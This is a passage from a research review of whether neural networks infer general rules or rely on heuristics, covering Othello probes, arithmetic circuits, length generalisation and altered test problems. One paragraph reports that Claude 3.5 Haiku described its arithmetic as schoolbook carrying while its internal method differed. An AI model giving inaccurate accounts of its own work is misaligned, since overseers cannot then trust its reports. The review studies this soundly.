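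Lin and colleagues found similar specialisation in how the network chooses legal moves. They counted 1,036 arrangements of discs in a line that can make a move legal. For 75.2% of these, they found a unit in the middle and later layers that detects the arrangement almost perfectly. Under a looser standard, the figure was 90.6%. Other units seem to respond to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corners are never legal in the first few moves. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only heuristics.

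Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting each unit with a short decision tree, which asks at most four questions about the board. In one layer, these trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in each of 913 of the 2,048 units. The researchers then switched off the units that, according to the trees, detect one particular line. Outside the middle of the board, the probability of the move that this line made legal fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different line made the same move legal. This difference suggests that the trees describe real causes. But in about two-thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

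The network doesn't always seem to need its board either. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appear in earlier layers than the complete board does. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so an easier method may be enough. But editing the board still changed the predictions as expected in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network apparently uses both the board and the easier method.

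### Beliefs about a hidden process

The moves in Othello determine the board exactly, but in many other situations the data give only uncertain evidence about the process behind them. Suppose a machine has three hidden states, A, B and C, and emits the token "a" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.1 in each of the others. An observer who starts out thinking the states equally likely and sees "a" should give state A a probability of 0.8. The observer then allows for the chance that the machine has changed state and repeats the calculation for the next token.

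After each token, the observer's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For some machines, the beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict the tokens from a machine of this kind. They found a linear map from the activations to the triangle that reproduced the fractal, even though the network had received only tokens and no information about the hidden states.

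Shai and colleagues also trained a network on the output of a machine that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so a network that kept only what it needed for the next prediction could discard the first bit's value at that point. When the researchers read several layers together, they found that the network represented the ideal observer's beliefs, which include what a bit implies for later bits.

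Follow-up work, which Cao and colleagues summarise, suggests that the network reaches these beliefs differently from the ideal observer. Attention adds up small corrections from each earlier token in parallel, while the ideal observer revises one belief step by step. As with the Othello board, the state inside the network matches the hidden process even though the network doesn't calculate it by the standard method.

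The linear map is still a probe, so by itself it doesn't show that the network uses the beliefs. The task also favoured this result, because predicting such a machine as well as possible requires tracking something equivalent to the beliefs. With ordinary text, a network may have many ways to predict nearly as well without modelling the process that produced the text.

### How language models add

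In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several language models do simple arithmetic using a fairly small set of important units, each of which makes certain answers more likely when the numbers in the problem fit some pattern. For the problem 226 − 68, for example, one unit might promote answers between 150 and 180 and another might promote answers that end in 8. Together those two units favor 158, 168 and 178, and others help to single out 158. No unit works out the answer on its own, but their combined effect makes the correct number the most likely. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics".

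They also looked at a model at different points in its training and found that the heuristics were already the main source of its accuracy early on. By contrast, the small networks that learned modular addition started with stored answers and later replaced them with an exact method.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They approximated its computation with a second network whose units were easier to interpret, followed the connections between those units, and checked the main ones by intervening on the original model. The model works along two paths at once. One estimates that the answer is around 92, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that it ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

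The last-digit path looks like a stored table of single-digit sums, but the model also used it for sums that were not written out. The researchers found the same components active when the model predicted the year of a numbered journal volume, which requires adding the volume number to a starting year. The model could therefore use the same arithmetic in different contexts, which a learner that had only memorised answers to written sums would not do.

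When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. That description presumably comes from explanations people have written, whereas the model developed its actual method by learning to get the right answers. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence about what happened inside it.

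### Streets that don't exist

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that good predictions don't guarantee a good model of the world. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. The models almost always proposed legal turns and could find valid routes between new pairs of points. The researchers then worked out the street map that best fit the routes, and it included many streets that don't exist, some running in impossible directions or crossing over other streets.

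Ordinary tests did not reveal this because they check only one turn at a time. Vafa and colleagues compared whole continuations instead. If two routes have reached the same junction and have the same destination, any directions that work after one must work after the other. If they have reached different junctions, some directions should work after only one of them. The taxi models often failed these tests and also handled detours badly. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, one model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

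In 2025 Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to planets. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions very well. Newton's law explains these orbits by the force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further to output the force and then searched for a formula that described its answers. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and they got a different one for each sample of solar systems.

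This shows that the network had not inferred the generating rule in the strict sense, since Newton's law had produced every orbit it was trained on. The network may still have learned a compact rule. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, and Kepler's description is good enough to predict a planet's position. A network that had learned something like Kepler's laws would pass the prediction test and still fail the test for force.

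### Logic problems and reinforcement learning

Several studies from 2026 look for more explicit reasoning. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four language models problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (not A or not B). C is". The answer is True, but changing B to True makes it False. The researchers copied activations from one version of a problem into the other, one position at a time, and measured how much the answer changed. The stated facts mattered most in the early layers, the logical formula in the middle layers, and the final question in the late layers. In separate ablation tests, this order stayed the same even when the formula came before the facts in the prompt.

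Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of a structured process inside the models. It may be, but a model has to know the facts before it can evaluate the formula, so almost any working method would show roughly this order, whether it used a stored truth table or a general grasp of "or". The analysis also covers only problems where the model answered both versions correctly, which was 75.4% of the pairs for one model and 35.1% for another. Guessing between True and False would get both versions right a quarter of the time, so the second model's set probably includes many lucky guesses.

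*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on questions that need several steps. To name the capital of the country that contains Lyon, for example, a model can identify France and then find its capital, or it can rely on "Lyon" and "Paris" often appearing together. In one experiment, researchers found a representation of the intermediate step when models worked through such questions, but not when they took a shortcut. Removing the shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three. The survey also describes a small transformer that finds paths through a branching diagram by working backwards from the goal, one level per layer. When it doesn't have enough layers, it falls back on a heuristic that looks one step ahead. This is what the mixed view would predict, with the network's depth limiting the procedure.

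To find out what reinforcement learning adds to a small language model, Nagar and Tan trained three models by rewarding them for good moves in noughts and crosses. With the same answer format, the untrained models chose a best move 0.4–8% of the time, and the trained ones 27–76%. Yet when Nagar and Tan used probes to examine what the models represented, they found almost no change. The probes could already identify perfectly whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed before training, and their scores for strategic situations and the board's symmetries changed by less than 0.01. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models had become better at using information already in the prompt and had not developed strategic concepts.

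Some of their other results support this. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when they drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in words. But the models learned about equally well when the experimenters kept every rotation and reflection of the test boards out of training, which is hard to explain if the models were recalling boards. The probes also read the activations only at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote its chain of thought, so they would have missed any reasoning in that text, as Nagar and Tan acknowledge.

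Reinforcement learning produced a different result in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports that the network represents the best moves some way into the future, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in certain positions. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 positions and may be too small to require looking ahead, so findings from it may not apply to every model trained with reinforcement learning.

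### Whether the mess is in the network or in the tools

Furman thinks that networks learn programs, so he has to explain why they look so untidy. He cites a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used methods from neuroscience to analyse a simulated microprocessor running three old video games, including *Donkey Kong*. They removed its transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might have called one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", but it would have been doing some simple operation that the game happened to need. The methods failed to find the programs that the chip was running.

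Furman argues that neural networks may be in the same position. A unit that takes part in several unrelated tasks looks messy, but units would also look this way if a program were spread over many of them. On his account, the clean circuits for modular addition are exceptions, in which the program is readable only because the network was small and strongly regularised.

The argument does show that untidy findings are weak evidence against learned programs, but how weak depends on how good the tools are. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a network contains a compact program. If the tools would find such a program half the time, a failed search should lower that probability to 33%. If they would find it only 5% of the time, the probability falls only to about 49%. But tools that miss most programs can hardly support the rule-inference view either, except in the few networks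 where they succeed. If clean circuits count in favour of the view and tangled ones never count against it, the view doesn't predict what the next network will look like.

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the tangle may be real. They compared networks that draw a picture by calculating the colour at each position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. They then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. The outputs were practically identical, but the networks worked very differently inside. Changing one weight in an evolved network that drew a skull could open and close the mouth, while changing a weight in the trained network usually distorted the picture in ways that made no sense.

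They call the second kind of structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one thing, such as the left-right symmetry of a face, in several unconnected places, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They hypothesize that large models have the same problem and that more data may hide it without removing it.

The experiment shows that two networks can produce identical outputs without having learned the same thing. It is less informative about language models, because each trained network had to reproduce only one picture, which did not require learning how mouths move. Varied data might well force a network to separate features that it can mix when trained on a single picture.

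### When many heuristics amount to an algorithm

Readers of Lin and colleagues' report questioned whether the Othello network's many small rules, or heuristics, exclude an algorithm. One of them described a standard circuit for adding binary numbers quickly. Each component does a trivial operation on a few bits, all at about the same time, and someone inspecting the components individually would see no algorithm. The same would be true of an ordinary program for checking Othello moves if all its checks ran in parallel.

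The reader suggested checking whether a short description could generate the whole list of components. An engineer can explain in a few lines how to build the adding circuit for numbers of any length, whereas a list of unrelated facts has no such short description.

The 1,036 lines in Othello pass this test because one sentence generates them all: a line starts from any square, runs in any of the eight directions, crosses one or more of the opponent's discs, and stops at one of the player's own. An eight-by-eight board has 336 such lines along the rows, 336 along the columns and 364 along the diagonals. A network with a reliable detector for each line would be applying the rule of the game, even if it had learned every detector separately.

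The Othello network falls somewhat short of an algorithm, because some of the lines have no precise detector and many of the rules it uses to work out the board are only usually right. The arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found are further from an algorithm, since no short rule seems to explain why a unit should respond to answers between 150 and 180. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are closer to one, because combining an estimate with an exact last digit always gives the right answer if the estimate is off by less than 5.

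An incomplete list can be almost as accurate as a complete one on typical cases, because the missing entries are often rare ones. A simple program that checked every line would never choose an illegal move, but the Othello network chooses one about once in 10,000 predictions. Lin and colleagues suggest that these errors may come from rare positions that its heuristics handle badly.

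## Performance beyond the training distribution

Testing a network on unusual inputs is the natural way to look for gaps in its heuristics. But such a test helps to settle what the network has learned only if the three views imply different results, and for some kinds of unusual input they imply the same result.

### What each view predicts

| Change from training | Brute-force view | Rule-inference view | Mixed view |
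|---|---|---|---|
| New mixtures of familiar inputs | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds, except on some rare cases |
| Longer inputs | Gets worse as length grows | Succeeds, given enough memory and depth | Succeeds if the procedure is easy for the architecture |
| New combinations of known parts | Succeeds only if they resemble trained combinations | Succeeds | Succeeds once each part has appeared in enough combinations |
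| Values outside the trained range | Falls back on the nearest trained values | Succeeds as long as the rule holds there | Depends on how varied the trained values were |
| A changed rule | Fails until retrained | Fails until retrained | Fails until retrained |

On all three views, a network should succeed when only the mixture of examples changes. A network trained on mostly daytime photographs and some night ones should handle a test with equal numbers of each, because it has seen both kinds. It should fail on all three views when the rule changes, because nothing in the old data could reveal the new rule. A network that had inferred the old rule might even do worst, like someone who had identified the sine wave before Hasson and colleagues replaced it with an arbitrary curve.

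The other three changes distinguish the two views, but both failure and success can mislead. An eight-layer transformer can have learned a rule but have too few layers to carry out all its steps, just as someone who knows long multiplication can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head. Success can mislead because dense training data may let a network handle a seemingly new input by interpolation. The most informative experiments therefore train networks from scratch on data that the experimenters wrote themselves.

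### Longer inputs

A rule such as "reverse the string" applies at any length, so a network can easily be tested on longer strings than it was trained on. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. They took the tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. Checking whether a string contains an odd number of 1s (parity) requires only a fixed number of internal states. Reversing a string requires a stack, which gives access only to the item stored last. Duplicating a string requires a tape that the machine can read and write at any point.

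The table gives the best score from ten runs, as the percentage of output symbols that were correct. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Recurrent network | Recurrent network with a stack | Recurrent network with a tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reversing a string | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Duplicating a string | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
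| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a state of fixed size from each symbol to the next. When trained to reverse strings of at most 40 symbols, such a network failed on longer strings, but a network trained in the same way with a stack succeeded. It stored each symbol on the stack until the input ended, then removed them one by one, as a programmer would. The plain network's failure therefore seems to come from a lack of memory, and the other network's success on strings longer than those in its training supports the rule-inference view.

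The transformers' poor scores on parity are harder to explain by limited memory, because the task needs hardly any. Delétang and colleagues suspected the positional encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position, because these take new values on longer inputs. Activations in the first layer looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150. A proponent of the brute-force view could say that the longer strings had left the interpolation zone. The experiment also made the transformers answer without writing any intermediate text.

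### Programs that suit a transformer

Whether a rule counts as short depends on the language used to state it, and ordinary programming languages may be the wrong ones for predicting what a transformer will learn. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers do. Their restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops and allows almost no arithmetic on positions. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to perform a task on inputs longer than those it was trained on if a simple RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them.

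Copying illustrates the conjecture. Suppose the network has to copy "a c d b" and has just written c. It can find c in the original and write the symbol that followed it, d. This works at any length as long as no symbol repeats. In "a b a a b", the symbol a is followed by both a and b, so the network has to keep track of its position instead, which RASP-L doesn't allow. Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, all different, copied strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings contained only two symbols, with many repeats, they failed on longer ones.

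Counting, sorting and finding the most common symbol also have short RASP-L programs, and transformers generalized to longer inputs on all three. Those trained to count through sequences of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 150. But transformers did no better than chance on parity and ordinary addition when inputs were only five tokens longer than those in training.

Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to help networks succeed at tasks they had failed. When two numbers are added, carries move from right to left, but a language model writes from left to right, so they had the network write the answer backwards. They also put a matching letter before each digit so that the network could find the right pair. For 54 + 37, the network reads "a5b4 + a3b7" and writes "b1a9". With this format, most networks trained on sums of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers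 perfectly, even when a carry ran through every digit. With the digits in the usual order, the networks failed on such sums until the training data included many more long carries. For parity, having the network write whether the count so far was odd or even after each 1 had a similar effect.

The conjecture predicted these results, but the brute-force view didn't. The results also count against a simple version of the rule-inference view, because reversing the digits leaves the rule for addition unchanged. Zhou and colleagues claim only that RASP-L predicts what transformers learn, and they leave open whether the trained weights resemble the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) is more sceptical. It argues that large transformers with random starting weights probably mix many computations together, so training may not easily find a short program even if one exists.

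Changing the architecture can also help. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems. These models generalized to longer inputs better than ordinary transformers did on copying, parity and addition, which suggests that some of the earlier failures came from too few computation steps.

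### How long the training examples must be

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. The learner sees every input up to some length and picks a transformer that fits them all and scores as low as possible on a measure of complexity. Only finitely many procedures fall below any fixed level of complexity. Each wrong one gives a wrong answer at some length, and the learner drops it once the training inputs reach that length, so eventually only procedures that are right at every length remain.

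The theorem applies to tasks that a transformer can solve with limited use of positions. Many of these tasks can be solved in C-RASP, a programming language that works mainly by counting. To check whether a string has more a's than b's, for example, a program counts both and compares the totals. But no C-RASP program can check whether a string of a's, b's and e's would end in b if the e's were removed. A person can see at once that "aabee" would and "abaee" wouldn't. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules like these. The training strings had up to 50 symbols, and the test strings had 101–150. The transformers succeeded on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four.

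The theorem doesn't give the length that training inputs must have. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived the first estimates of that length for transformers with one or two layers. In a simple case, the network's output depends on the share of tokens of each type, so a string of 5,000 tokens in which 60% are 1s has nearly the same effect as a string of 50 with the same share. If two such networks give the same outputs on all the short strings, they must give nearly the same outputs on the long ones too.

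This proof supports a good counterargument for the brute-force view. If the network succeeds on a long input because it represents it much like a short one, the success resembles the interpolation that Bonnasse-Gahot described. A near tie would be a better test of whether the network counts. No string of 50 tokens has a majority as proportionally slim as 2,501 to 2,499, so the network couldn't match that case to a short one.

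Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no general method can calculate a sufficient training length, even for C-RASP programs with two layers and a known maximum size. They showed that such a program can encode an equation and accept a string only if its letter counts solve the equation. For example, the smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 in positive whole numbers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program that encodes this equation therefore rejects every string shorter than about two billion letters, and no shorter string can distinguish it from a program that rejects everything. For other equations, no general method can determine whether a solution exists.

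This is a worst case, and real tasks may be much easier. Yang and colleagues found that a sufficient training length can be computed for transformers that use fixed precision, as real ones do, but that it can grow exponentially with the size of the program. They also describe an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with up to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but couldn't add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) likewise finds that training on longer strings can be exponentially more efficient than training on more strings of the same length. A failure just beyond the trained length may therefore mean only that the training examples were too short to rule out a heuristic.

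C-RASP has predicted well so far, but not perfectly. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do. They trained networks on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to 256, with three model sizes and nine kinds of positional encoding. C-RASP correctly predicted success or failure on 13 of 16 tasks, more than any other theory. However, the networks failed on 10 of the 16, so predicting failure every time would have been right on 10.

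C-RASP wrongly predicted success on two tasks with brackets nested to a limited depth, and failure on the task of finding an earlier copy of a symbol and reporting what came next. The last task requires attention whose target depends on the content of the tokens, and Altabaa and colleagues used a plain version of C-RASP that can't describe such attention. They also found that transformers couldn't fit even the training data for parity, so that failure is evidence about training, not about whether a learned rule extends to longer inputs.

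### New combinations of known parts

People who understand "jump" and "walk twice" also understand "jump twice". In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether recurrent networks could do the same. They used SCAN, an artificial language in which the correct response to "jump twice" is JUMP JUMP. Networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got over 99% of the rest right. But when "jump" appeared in training only as a single-word command, the networks got at best about 1% of the longer commands with "jump" right, even though their training included the other verbs in all kinds of commands.

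The networks did much better with "turn left". After seeing this command only on its own, they scored about 90% on longer commands that contained it. The action for turning left had also appeared in the responses to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had practice in combining it with other actions. A learner with a general rule for "twice" shouldn't need this practice. The experiment is good evidence that a network can score well on a random test set without having such a rule.

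In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported success with a transformer trained on a long series of small tasks. They kept changing which word stood for which action, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to work them out from a few examples each time. After this training, it made almost no errors on new commands with "jump". On a separate test with invented words, it did about as well as people, who gave the expected answer roughly 80% of the time. It still failed completely on SCAN commands that needed longer responses than those in training.

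This shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to recombine words systematically when memorizing their meanings doesn't help. Defenders of the brute-force view can answer that the network was interpolating between tasks instead of between commands, since each new task resembled thousands of earlier ones. The network's failure with longer responses fits that answer. But a learner that can combine any new verb with "twice" has learned a rule about verbs, even if the rule covers a limited range.

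Nouha Dziri and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers solve multi-step problems by "linearised subgraph matching". A multiplication can be drawn as a graph in which each point is an intermediate result, with arrows to the results that depend on it. On their account, the network matches pieces of this graph to ones in its training data and combines the answers, without a procedure for the whole problem. They found that correct answers were more likely than wrong ones to come from problems whose pieces had appeared in the training data. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. GPT-3, after further training on a very large set of multiplications, was almost perfect on problems of the sizes in that set but failed on larger ones.

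They also argued that errors build up over many steps. A network that gets each step right 99% of the time gets 100 steps right in a row only about 37% of the time. But errors also build up for someone who knows the procedure and sometimes slips, so this doesn't favour matching over rules. The link between correct answers and familiar pieces is better evidence for matching, although a network that had learned reusable steps would also depend on having practised them.

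Gray replies that the hidden entry in the cellular automaton had no subgraph to match, and that failures on longer inputs reflect specific problems with length and position. The reply refutes the claim that transformers can only match what they have seen, but not Dziri and colleagues' evidence about multiplication. In the experiment with pairs of operations, Gray also tested whether the network treats the two operations separately. When Gray changed the numbers that determined one operation, the network named the new operation in 77–100% of cases and usually kept its answer for the other.

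In 2025 Hoyeon Chang and colleagues studied how much of the possible material a network must see before it can recombine the parts. In their tasks, a network combines two inputs into a hidden intermediate result and then combines that result with a third input. A learner can treat two pairs of inputs as interchangeable if the training data show them leading to the same answers when combined with the same third inputs. It can then handle a new case by swapping one pair for the other. They found that the data needed for this grew at least as fast as the square of the number of symbols, and that using networks about 20 times larger didn't reduce the amount.

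Nadgir and colleagues' result is much more encouraging, since the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of distinct steps, but it applies when the steps are visible in the text. Together the two results suggest that networks recombine steps far more easily when they can write down intermediate results. That favours the mixed view and gives it a testable prediction. But combining parts doesn't solve the problem of length. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a combination of models can do a combined task at a given length, but only if each model can already do its own part at that length.

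### Values outside the trained range

Some of the best evidence for the brute-force view comes from experiments with simulated physics. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models on simulated balls that moved in straight lines, collided or fell. The models had to generate the rest of each video from its first few frames. When the balls' speeds and sizes were within the trained ranges, the models predicted their motion very accurately, and accuracy improved further with more data and larger models. Outside those ranges the errors were many times larger, and scaling up hardly reduced them.

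The kind of error matters more than its size. Kang and colleagues trained some models on slow and fast balls but left out the speeds in between. When shown a ball of medium speed, these models tended to slow it down or speed it up until it resembled a training case. Models trained with a narrower gap between speeds handled the missing speeds better. Other models learned from red balls and blue squares. When shown a new pairing of colour and shape, they tended to keep the colour and change the shape to match the training videos. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models were copying the nearest training example.

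The rule for a ball moving at a steady speed is about as short as a physical law can be, since the ball moves the same distance in every frame. If training strongly favoured short procedures, one would expect the models to learn this rule. A defender of rule inference can answer that the rule is short only once positions and speeds are known, and the models had to extract these from images. The defender can add that the training data didn't penalise a model for treating each range of speeds separately. Both answers are reasonable, but millions of videos produced by a simple law still weren't enough to make the models infer it.

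The same models did better with new combinations. Kang and colleagues trained them on scenes with several interacting objects and tested them on sets of objects that hadn't appeared together in training. As the number of different combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of videos that people judged physically wrong fell from 67% to 10%. In this study, more varied training improved performance on new combinations, while scale did little for values outside the training range, so it would be misleading to call the models' generalisation simply good or poor.

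### Written reasoning under controlled training

Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues applied the same approach to chains of thought in 2025. They trained small transformers from scratch to change strings of letters using two operations. One replaced each letter with the one a fixed distance along the alphabet, and the other moved the letters to new positions in the string. Each problem required the network to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate result. The network made no errors on problems like those in training. But a network trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations solved almost none of the problems that used the fourth. Networks trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of other lengths. Sometimes a network wrote plausible steps and then gave a wrong answer.

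Zhao and colleagues called chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution. They found that a very small amount of further training on a new task restored the network's performance, and concluded that the training had merely widened the range of data the network covered. But the network may have needed only a few examples because it already had most of the procedure. The speed of recovery is therefore weak evidence for either interpretation.

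The software engineer Sean Goedecke objected that much of reasoning involves reconsidering and choosing between options, which shifting letters doesn't require, and that results from such small networks may be weak evidence about large ones. He pointed out that people also reason badly in unfamiliar situations. These objections limit what the experiment shows about commercial models, but they don't explain why the networks failed at such an easy task.

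The narrow training data provide a better explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that even counting, which transformers normally extend well to new lengths, didn't extend at all when every training sequence had the same length. Gray's networks did much better on a missing pair of operations, but they had trained on 48 other pairs, while Zhao and colleagues' networks had trained on only three. With so few pairs, a network can fit the training data without learning each operation separately. Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows that written steps alone don't make a network general, which is consistent with the mixed view. It doesn't show that a network trained on varied reasoning would fail in the same way.

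### When the training data are the web

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what the network had been trained on, which nobody knows in the same detail for a large language model. Gray gives this as a reason for using tiny networks, since one can rarely rule out that a vast, unpublished training set contained something similar to a test question.

Even with a complete copy of the training data, whether a problem lies outside it would depend on whether one describes the problem as a whole or by its steps. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers. Nadgir and colleagues put the size of the largest training sets at around 10¹³ tokens, so even if every token were a different multiplication, the data would cover only about one pair in 800. A random multiplication of this size is therefore almost certainly new as a piece of text. But school textbooks contain every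 single-digit product in the calculation, along with worked examples of the method, so the steps lie well inside the training data.

Searching the training data for phrases from a test question finds copies but misses paraphrases, translations and problems with the same structure. Measuring similarity with a network's own activations might catch these, but the result depends on what the network has learned to treat as similar, which is part of what the test is meant to measure. Using questions written after training ended avoids exact copies, but most new questions resemble old ones. Developers also train models on generated problems that they don't publish, so outsiders can't reconstruct the training distribution from the public web.

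This makes it tempting to explain results after the fact. If a model succeeds, a critic can say that the problem must have been close to its training data, and if it fails, that the problem was outside. A defender can likewise blame each failure on a lack of depth or memory. Either position becomes testable only if its holder says beforehand which inputs are far from the training data and how performance should change with distance. Testers of large models often avoid having to define this distance by altering familiar problems, which requires assuming only that the original is more familiar than the altered version.

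## Altered and new problems given to language models

A tester can alter a familiar problem in two ways. One is to change the names and numbers in a school arithmetic problem but keep its structure. A model that has the rule should do as well as before, while one that relies on resemblance to the original may do worse. The other is to change the structure but keep almost the same wording, so that the familiar answer is now wrong. This second test is often more informative, because a model that still gives the familiar answer has taken it from the original problem.

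*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes an altered version of a puzzle in which four people with supplies must cross a river in a boat that carries at most 100 kg. The altered version raises the limit to 300 kg. The people and supplies weigh 290 kg in all, so one crossing is enough. Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, added up the weights, noted that 290 kg was within the limit, and then wrote that everyone couldn't go at once. It proposed five crossings, one of which carried 170 kg, so its plan broke the original limit and ignored the new one. This answer is hard to explain except by the influence of the original puzzle.

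### Familiar procedures under unfamiliar conditions

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) kept the procedure for a task but changed the conditions. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten, 27 + 62 is 100. Someone who understands carrying can do both sums. Other tasks included judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and running programs in an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0.

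Across 11 tasks, GPT-4 and three other models did much worse under the altered conditions. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but on most tasks the models still did better than chance. A model might also fail because it ignored the new condition, so Wu and colleagues added simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check for this. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the full task.

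The errors suggest that the models did better with familiar material. They added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. A general procedure for carrying would work equally well in any base. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 placed chords best in one that guitarists commonly use. But models that did better on the ordinary tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones, which suggests that part of their skill transferred. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum, which is close to the mixed view.

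It is hard to make an altered task exactly as difficult as the original. A musician asked for a melody in a new key may have to recall it in the familiar key and then transpose it, which adds a step. People would probably also be slower at arithmetic in base 9. Wu and colleagues expect that people would succeed given enough time, but they didn't test this. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic without closing it. All four models date from early 2023, before developers began training models to write long chains of thought, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

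Other researchers have disputed a similar result for analogies. If "abc" changes to "abd", "ijk" should change to "ijl". Critics of an earlier study scrambled the alphabet, so that a different letter follows k, and reported that language models struggled. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied with evidence that models could solve the scrambled versions too, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*.

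### New numbers in school problems

The most cited test of this kind uses GSM8K, a public collection of school arithmetic problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made GSM-NoOp, a set of problems with an added clause that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models they tested.

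| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

In one question with an added clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that models can't reason logically and instead imitate the steps of solutions in their training data.

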